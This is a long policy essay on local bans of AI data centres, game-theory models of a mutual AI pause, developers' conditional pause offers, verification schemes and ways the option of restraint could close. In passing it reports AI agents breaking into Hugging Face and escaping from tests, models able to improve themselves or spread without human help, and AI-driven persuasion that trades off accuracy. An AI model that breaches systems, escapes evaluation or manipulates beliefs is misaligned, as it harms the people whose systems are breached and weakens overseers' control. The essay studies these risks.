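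Bommarito describes how bans spread in the waves he observed in Georgia and Michigan. News coverage alerts residents, neighbouring councils use the same lawyers and planning consultants, and local officials meet at regional planning bodies. A planning official in Northville, Michigan, said the city had watched its neighbours and wanted to act early. Opposition groups also help bans spread. The number of these groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

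Developers' usual threat is to build somewhere else, which doesn't work on people who want them to leave. Officials may still want the tax revenue, but a very large data centre employs only about 50 to 150 permanent staff, so residents have few jobs to lose.

The formula also implies that the cascade stops at towns where t is greater than h, because they want the data centre regardless of how many other places pass moratoria. Developers need only enough willing towns with power and land, so construction could continue even if most of the country refused them.

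### What happened to the projects

Miklian has announcement dates for 898 projects. He calls a restriction early if it came in the month a project was announced or in the five months after. By October 2026, projects in counties with early restrictions were doing much worse than the others.

| Status in October 2026 | Early restriction in the county | All other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
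| Cancelled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |
| Still only announced | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |

Most of the difference in construction comes from timing. Of the 110 projects that faced an early restriction, 86 were announced in 2026 and had little time to break ground. When Miklian adjusted for announcement date and project size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to about 8, with an uncertainty interval from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more. In ten of the 24 cancellations, the developer withdrew before the county imposed its restriction, so restrictions did not cause all of them.

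Many restrictions also exempt the project that prompted them. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centres for 180 days but let two existing projects continue. Charlotte, North Carolina, did much the same in June.

This may explain Miklian's most surprising result. Construction started on 17 of 71 projects where residents had organized before the restriction, compared with one of 39 where he found no earlier opposition. He had expected the opposite. He suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to fight, but a moratorium on new applications then comes too late to stop that project. His sources may also have missed some protests. Still, the result fits the common-sense view that a limit works best when it is set before anyone has a project to defend.

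Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. That total combines projects that may be only months late with ones that will never open. Developers also move some projects elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* mentions one that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. It isn't yet possible to tell from Miklian's records which projects developers moved and which they abandoned, so the share that moved is unknown.

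There is no sign yet that local bans have restrained AI development as a whole. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to an October article in Fortune. These sums include chips and foreign sites, and the companies might have spent more without the restrictions. Developers had secured many of the sites they were building on in 2026 before the wave of restrictions began, so a slowdown could still come.

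### How long the bans last, and who can overrule them

Most restrictions are temporary. Among the 154 moratoria for which Bommarito could measure a length, the median was 365 days. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had created a new zoning district for technology. Coweta County, Georgia, replaced its pause with permanent rules. Other moratoria, such as those in Douglas and Troup counties, seem to have expired without replacement. Of the 603 restrictions Miklian counted, 548 were still active or extended in October 2026, but most were less than a year old. How long they last will become clearer in 2027, when many come up for renewal.

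Some of the November measures should last longer. Ten Ohio cities and villages wrote limits on large data centres into their charters, as Ruddock (2026) recounts in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. A council can't remove a charter limit without voters' approval.

Some state governments have stopped local moratoria. Bommarito found that Virginia and Pennsylvania do not allow them, and in 2025 West Virginia passed a law specifically against local bans on data centres. Virginia's position matters most because it has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Officials in Loudoun County, at the centre of that cluster, concluded that they had no power to impose a blanket moratorium and made developers apply for special permission instead. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (2026), a state senator's threat of legal action led officials in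 Hood County, Texas, to reject a ban.

States can also strengthen local control. Pennsylvania now requires a local government's consent before the state will issue permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

Congress could override local bans on data centres nationwide. In 1996 it barred towns from prohibiting mobile phone service, though it left them some control over individual masts. President Trump has urged mayors and governors to welcome data centres, but several senators elected in November campaigned against the facilities or their tax breaks, which makes a similar law less likely for now.

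### Electricity bills or AI itself

Voters mostly gave local reasons. Trapnell lists data centres' demand for water, electricity and land, and the noise from their cooling systems and generators. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasizes anger over utility costs and pollution. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) adds concern about local control and the economic effects of AI.

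In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that voters also want a pause on AI development itself. He cites national polls in which most Americans favour one. He also points to Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after a campaign focused on a data centre moratorium. Krueger founded a non-profit that warns of AI's dangers, so he has an interest in this reading, but in the polls many people who dislike data centres also want AI to slow down.

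Those polls don't show why people voted as they did. In Texas, Democrats won several statewide offices in a year of anger about prices and the Trump administration, and Ruddock warns that a single issue rarely decides such races. Voters' motives are clearer in the local measures, which dealt only with data centres, but opposition to a data centre isn't necessarily opposition to AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could still vote against a noisy data centre next door.

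American towns were also restricting wind and solar farms long before the AI boom. Bommarito cites a national database with 838 local ordinances on where solar farms may go. Most people who oppose a solar farm near their home are probably not trying to end solar power, and the same may be true of people who oppose data centres. But few local disputes of this kind have spread as fast as those over data centres, so dislike of AI and its owners may have added to the usual complaints.

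New laws may help to separate the two motives. Pennsylvania now makes developers of data centres pay for their own energy infrastructure, and New York is working on rules to protect customers from higher bills. If opposition fades where such rules work, most opponents were probably worried about costs, but if it persists, Krueger's explanation becomes more plausible.

A company can meet the local objections by paying for a power station, installing quieter fans or choosing a more remote site, and then train the same model there. Krueger thinks a moratorium on new data centres is not enough. He wants governments to limit the production of the chips used to train AI, which town councils cannot do.

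## AI developers and governments that will stop only if others do

National governments and AI developers make the decisions about chips and training. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had said they wanted to slow down, but hardly any had offered to do so alone. Whether such conditional offers can lead to restraint depends on which of two situations the companies and governments are in.

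### Two situations that sound alike

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Promises to hold back are little use, because each party gains by breaking its own. In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Everyone racing and everyone holding back are both stable outcomes of that game, so enough confidence can tip the parties from the first to the second. Parties in a prisoner's dilemma can't tip unless something changes the payoffs, as the trade ban did in Barrett's account of the ozone treaty.

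Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, since AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well. A developer that knew its rivals had stopped would pull ahead in a prisoner's dilemma but would stop too in an assurance game. A developer's promise to stop if others do doesn't show which game it is playing, because a company that meant to pull ahead would also want its rivals to stop and would make the same promise.

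### How much fear is enough

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence first. A safe win is worth 1, and the other payoffs depend on four numbers.

- **W** is the winner's advantage. A state that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
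- **C** is the harm if the winner's system escapes control. Both states suffer it, whichever of them built the system.
- **s** is the chance that a state keeps control of its system if it wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers.
- **σ** is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed matters.

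If r is the rival's chance of keeping control, a state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Take two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each wins half the time if both make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time, because safety work slows the other down. The formula then gives these payoffs for two levels of fear:

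| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, losing control is as bad as a safe win is good. Racing is then the better choice whether the rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06), so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33. A state then does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, which is an assurance game.

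In general, a state will stick to a joint pause if:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1

Here s is the value for racing, p is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed gained by racing. For the two equal states, the threshold is 1.59. A state would pause even against a racing rival only if C were above 8.86. That figure is high because the rival will probably win anyway, so pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12.

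Between those two figures, the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. The same formula shows how confident a state has to be that its rival will pause before it does better by pausing too:

| C | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | None |

Each percentage is a tipping point for a population of two. More fear or a smaller prize lowers it. If the loser of a safe race kept 0.3 instead of nothing, a joint pause would be stable at any C above 0.81. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore partly substitute for fear.

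Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing. They cite the open letters since 2023, polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is good evidence that officials worry more than they did. It is weak evidence about C, which compares the harm of losing control with the value of winning, because a government can become more afraid of AI and more eager to own it at the same time. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

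### Where the model is generous

The two states in the example were equally capable. Suppose instead that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The rival does best to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The rival would keep to a joint pause only if C were above about 3.6. The state that is behind is therefore harder to keep in a joint pause. In this race that is China, whose best models are some months behind the American ones.

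Both states also have the same C in the model. If one government puts it at 3 and the other at 1, the second will race even if the first pauses. The first can foresee this and prefers to race if its rival does, so it will race too. The less frightened government therefore decides the outcome for both, and a campaign that alarms only one of them may not change it.

Each state is also assumed to know how far ahead or behind it is. Following earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Roussel and colleagues expect that doubt about this would make a moratorium easier. But the secrecy that creates this doubt also hides cheating on a moratorium.

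Verification can change the payoffs as well as the parties' confidence. If the earlier prisoner's dilemma with C = 1 had inspectors who might discover a secret race early enough for the other state to resume racing without having lost any ground, a cheater who was caught would end up with 0.28 instead of 0.57. When the chance of being caught is above about 24 percent, cheating on a compliant state is worse on average than complying, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Real inspectors would have to catch cheaters more often than that, because the other state would lose some ground before they raised the alarm. Their task also gets harder as training becomes easier to hide.

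The model's most generous assumption is that a pause removes all risk and that somebody then builds superintelligence safely. If pausing still left a 5 percent risk, the threshold for the two equal states would rise from 1.59 to about 2. The model also has only two players who choose once, while the real race has at least five American developers, several Chinese ones, and governments that face elections. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more players.

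### What the developers have offered

Anthropic made the first clear conditional offer. On 4 June 2026 it warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors, and wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced models, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Its conditions were that several well-resourced labs in more than one country agree "to stop under the same conditions" and that each be able to check that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

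A party in an assurance game would take this position, but rivals had reasons to doubt it. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public just days before, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A joint halt would also have preserved Anthropic's place near the top of the field.

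The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories warned that AI research might soon be automated and outpace anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The site listed 1,171 employees at first. The programmer Willison found 1,324 on 2 August, and Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, gave the highest count, about 1,337, in *Import AI 467*.

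The letter's signatories did not promise to slow anything down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and that signatories disagree about what should follow. This vagueness attracted people who had rejected earlier appeals. Dean Ball had objected that the 2025 superintelligence statement never explained how a prohibition would work. He was at OpenAI by the time he signed the new letter, and wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary but that someone needed a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter still understated the danger. He doubted that "security measures" would work against machines that could improve themselves.

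Only a small share of lab employees signed the letter, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a rough count in which signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's company xAI was conspicuously absent. The letter's main effect was probably to help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, which John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave as his reason for signing.

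In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that executives and researchers were by then urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

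On 12 September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers must slow the rate at which their models improve. In an earlier essay he had dismissed substantial slowing as untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He now wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps.

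1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
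3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Only the first step was unconditional. It does not slow anything, but the other steps depend on it because it would let rivals check whether a company was keeping its word. The weakness is in the third step. Amodei assured his readers that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That might comfort an American, but a Chinese official would take it to mean that the proposal would keep China in second place.

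According to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026), Musk posted that Amodei was right, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Comparing the leaders' statements with what their companies did shows that most were not commitments, although the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described them as new commitments.

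| Developer | Words | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would slow down or pause with others under verification | Let in outside evaluators |
| OpenAI | Expects that the world will at some point need to pace AI | Paused its own training after the July breach, delayed its Astra model, let in outside assessors |
| Google | Senior DeepMind staff signed the letter | Joined a voluntary White House accord |
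| Meta | Its chief AI scientist signed the letter | Joined the accord |
| xAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay | Joined the accord |

OpenAI's two delays are the only cases in the table of a developer slowing its own work. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, and the Astra delay gave it time to strengthen safeguards. Both times OpenAI was dealing with its own problem and didn't wait for its rivals. Neither delay lasted, and in November OpenAI had another version of Astra on the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9.

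The outside evaluators are a better sign that one developer's move can prompt another's. In October, six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, received employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four such organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or responding to the White House accord of late September, which had encouraged similar steps. Either way, the step cost little money, and rivals may be much slower to copy one that reduces their revenue.

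In November, Amodei still opposed a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He did ask for laws with speed limits that would prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and he had earlier called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). A developer that wants a law to bind it and its competitors is offering to give up the chance to cheat. We can't tell from this offer which game the developer is in, since even in a prisoner's dilemma each party gains if a law stops them all.

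### What governments have done

The American government has shown that it can stop a particular model quickly. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls made some Anthropic models unavailable for weeks that summer, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out late. Officials had become gatekeepers after Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. But these controls lasted only weeks, and a developer can still train its next model while a release is held back.

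President Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown in mid-September, shifted slightly at the end of the month, when he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump called for more data centres on the same occasion (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). The accord covers how carefully companies build AI but doesn't limit how powerful it may become.

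In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill's definition was broad enough to cover existing systems. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

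The Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then control what comes to a vote. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban is close to the speed limits Amodei wants and addresses what the employees feared, so it seems the part most likely to survive. Some more moderate Democrats are also supportive. In *STATEMENT*, Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey congressman, endorses the employees' letter and calls for clear and mandatory rules.

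China's leaders have become more open about the danger. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on that risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If the leadership shares this view, China's C has risen. But Chinese companies are still investing heavily. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence.

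During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not restrain either side, but it could help each tell an accident from an attack, and the officials running it would get to know each other.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so would not cover such tests. Losing European customers would hurt a developer, but the developer could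 keep training models elsewhere.

Britain has mostly contributed by setting up institutions. It organized the Bletchley Park summit and opened a government institute to test advanced models. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes. The institutes could one day provide inspectors for an international agreement on AI, but so far none of them limits what a developer may build.

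### Ways to supply the missing confidence

The quickest proposal leaves governments out at first. On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with third-party checks. They explained in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the checking. However, competition authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow their products as a cartel, and state legislators cannot exempt anyone from federal law. The framework also has no way to bring in Chinese developers.

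Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that makes AI more dangerous. People could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central because the two governments don't trust each other. Large training runs need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could detect them. Research is much harder to police, because a few people with a good idea and a modest number of chips might make forbidden progress without inspectors noticing.

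The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that any such agreement could be ready in time, and calls Anthropic's offer an extremely complex process of arms control. It also warns that people might become unable to understand or monitor systems that keep rewriting their own algorithms. Inspectors can't certify a system as safe if they can't tell what it does. This is a good reason for an agreement to start with the amount of computing power, which inspectors can measure without understanding the models.

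David Krueger made a similar case to Canadian members of parliament, saying that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody could obtain huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them (openparliament.ca). He thinks developers keep going partly because they wrongly believe that nobody can stop the race. In an assurance game, such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects no halt has no reason to prepare for one.

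Under a proposed "hardwired pause", factories would make AI chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. A country could then expand its AI services without alarming its rivals, because a data centre full of these chips could not hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors would need to check only the type of chip, not what it was computing, which companies and armed forces would prefer to keep secret.

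The world already has millions of chips that can train models, and governments would have to register them, buy them back or wait for them to wear out. The line between running and training models is also less clear than it was, because developers now improve models largely by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the successes. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which inference-only chips could handle, and a developer could do the rest with a small stock of older chips. AI agents that carry out AI research would also run on inference-only chips. The proposal would therefore be more likely to slow a secret programme than to stop it, unless inspectors also controlled the older chips.

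### Who could go first

A single developer is badly placed to stop first, because it would lose customers and hardly lower the risk. The American developers could do more by slowing down together for as long as their lead over Chinese developers lasted, but xAI and Meta would have to join the companies whose leaders talk most about risk. Even then, they would need permission from US competition authorities.

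If the American government chose restraint, more developers and governments would follow than if any other did. A law could bind every developer in the country at once, so they would fear falling behind only China, and no longer each other. The United States also has influence over the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that the chip supply depends on. Britain and the European Union have few leading developers, so restraint there would add little, though their markets and inspectors would be valuable once an agreement existed.

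China is unlikely to stop first, because the state that is behind needs stronger reasons to hold back. American export controls widen the gap, which in the model increases how afraid the weaker state must be before it would honour a pause. But the controls also let the United States offer China access to chips that could run models but not train them. Together with a share of the benefits, that access would make second place more tolerable.

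The ozone treaty took effect only after a minimum number of countries had ratified it. Under a similar rule for AI, nobody would have to stop first. The American and Chinese governments could each sign a halt that took effect only when the other had signed and inspectors were at work in both countries. The first to sign would learn whether the other would stop if it had the chance, which speeches can't reveal.

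## How the option of restraint could be lost first

Inspectors can verify a halt only if they can find what they need to inspect. For now, training a leading model takes a huge data centre, chips from a handful of factories and a fairly small community of skilled researchers. All of that could change, and if it does so before enough governments want restraint, support could pass a tipping point too late for inspectors to verify a halt.

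### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty to limit the scale of AI training. Governments would have to cap the computing power of training runs, restrict research, and gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 15 developments that would undermine this plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

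| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking hardware | Evasion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research limits | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI |
| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help |
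| Political feasibility | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and his institute wants a halt. But his reasons for them are mostly practical, and they show why waiting produces hysteresis, where reversing a change is harder than preventing it.

A government that wants to know where new AI chips go can ask a few manufacturers. If chips end up in thousands of small facilities, some of them smuggled there without records, officials have to search for them one by one. Chips have not yet spread that widely, and most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. However, there are so many chips that a small percentage of them could be enough for one dangerous training run.

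Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates collected by Barnett range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 of the same chips in about four years. At the high rate, that reduction would take just over one year. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting smaller sites, because they could not reverse the discovery of better methods.

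Hysteresis, the difficulty of reversing a change, is greatest for the models themselves. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors need to watch only a small number of sites before a model is trained, but almost every group of chips that could run a copy afterwards. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it had done so. For a dangerous model that could spread by itself, Barnett cites a RAND report on measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and even that might not work.

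His definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could do enough AI research to build a dangerous successor, so the option of restraint might disappear before any AI system has hurt anyone.

### Dependence on AI

Dependence can grow without anyone breaking a rule or discovering anything. Suppose a hospital buys a system that writes its letters, and then lets its typists go. The hospital would have missed out on some savings if it had turned the system down, but giving it up five years later would mean recruiting and training a new department.

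AI has spread quickly among individuals and more slowly among businesses. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. In surveys by the US Census Bureau, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 percent in autumn 2023 to roughly 10 percent two years later.

The model of imitation among governments in March 2020 shows how dependence on AI could affect a cascade. In that model, a government acted once the share of other governments that had acted reached a threshold of (c − a)/d, where c is the cost of acting, a is the benefit at home and d is the pressure from others' example. If a is 4 and d is 8, the threshold is 25 percent when c is 6 and 75 percent when c is 10. If c is above 12, the government would not act even if every other government had. Dependence raises c, here the cost of restraint, a little each year, so a cascade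 that could have started with a few governments may later need most of them, and eventually can't start at all.

People can depend on AI without needing it to improve, though. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, so the hospital could keep its letter-writing system. Investors would lose much more, because they have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that technology shares fell on fears of slower construction when Democrats won Congress in November 2026. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). In late 2025, seven technology companies accounted for about a third of the value of the S&P 500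 share index, so a halt would also affect ordinary pension savers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system disobeying its owner.

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because nothing works without human labour.
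2. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the replacement more necessary.
3. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If wages shrink, people have less say in what the economy produces. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies also needs its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states do.
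4. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI, and the process repeats.

If this is right, people would gradually lose the means to demand restraint. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. AI researchers could slow the race by refusing to train more powerful models, but only until AI can do their jobs. After that, a secret programme would no longer need a few hundred leading researchers to stop publishing and move somewhere remote, so inspectors would lose one of the best signs that it exists.

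Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios only pushes societies towards disaster, without meaningful opposition, whereas in real history people organize, fight back and sometimes reverse a trend. He expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. The campaigns against data centres are some evidence for his view. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but doubt it, because economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural institutions people would use to resist.

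Americans still have votes that count and work that employers need, so the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is at most beginning. Many people use AI and still tell pollsters that they want the industry to slow down, so dependence on AI has not made them fond of the industry. For now, dependence on investment seems the larger obstacle to restraint.

### Campaign money

Industry money could stop a cascade among politicians if it made them afraid to support restraint. It has not done so yet. Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, wants light national rules that override state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) compares the network's results in the 2026 midterms with those of groups that wanted stronger rules.

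| Groups | Main donors | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 targets lost (one politician was on both lists) |

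The side that wanted stronger rules also spent more. Gage puts its spending at $44.4 million and the pro-industry network's at $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes another tracker's total of $79 million for both sides. The much larger figure in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), over $180 million, counts what AI companies and their leaders had given to political groups, including those Anthropic supports, rather than what the groups had spent on candidates.

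The most expensive contest was a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

These results are weak evidence about what money can do in elections. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and nearly all the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. The industry also hardly tested its strength in November. By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to figures from The Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Spending on safe seats makes a group look powerful cheaply. The cryptocurrency industry's main network claimed a win rate of about 92 percent,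 but White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that it had won all 74 races with a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The advertisements suggest that the industry knew AI was unpopular. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Some used slogans unrelated to AI, such as one saying a Democrat in Utah had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

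Leading the Future still has over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. Companies can also lobby whoever wins. Barnett rates company influence as reversible, and the midterm results support that rating. But in his analysis, company influence and dependence on AI make each other worse, so the influence may be harder to reverse once voters' jobs and savings rely on the industry.

### Simulated supporters

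AI can also be used to change what people believe, or what they believe about each other. In the largest study of whether AI can change people's own beliefs, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations moved people's opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 16 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. Somewhat more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, the participants were paid, and few people will discuss tax policy with a stranger's chatbot for several minutes without being paid.

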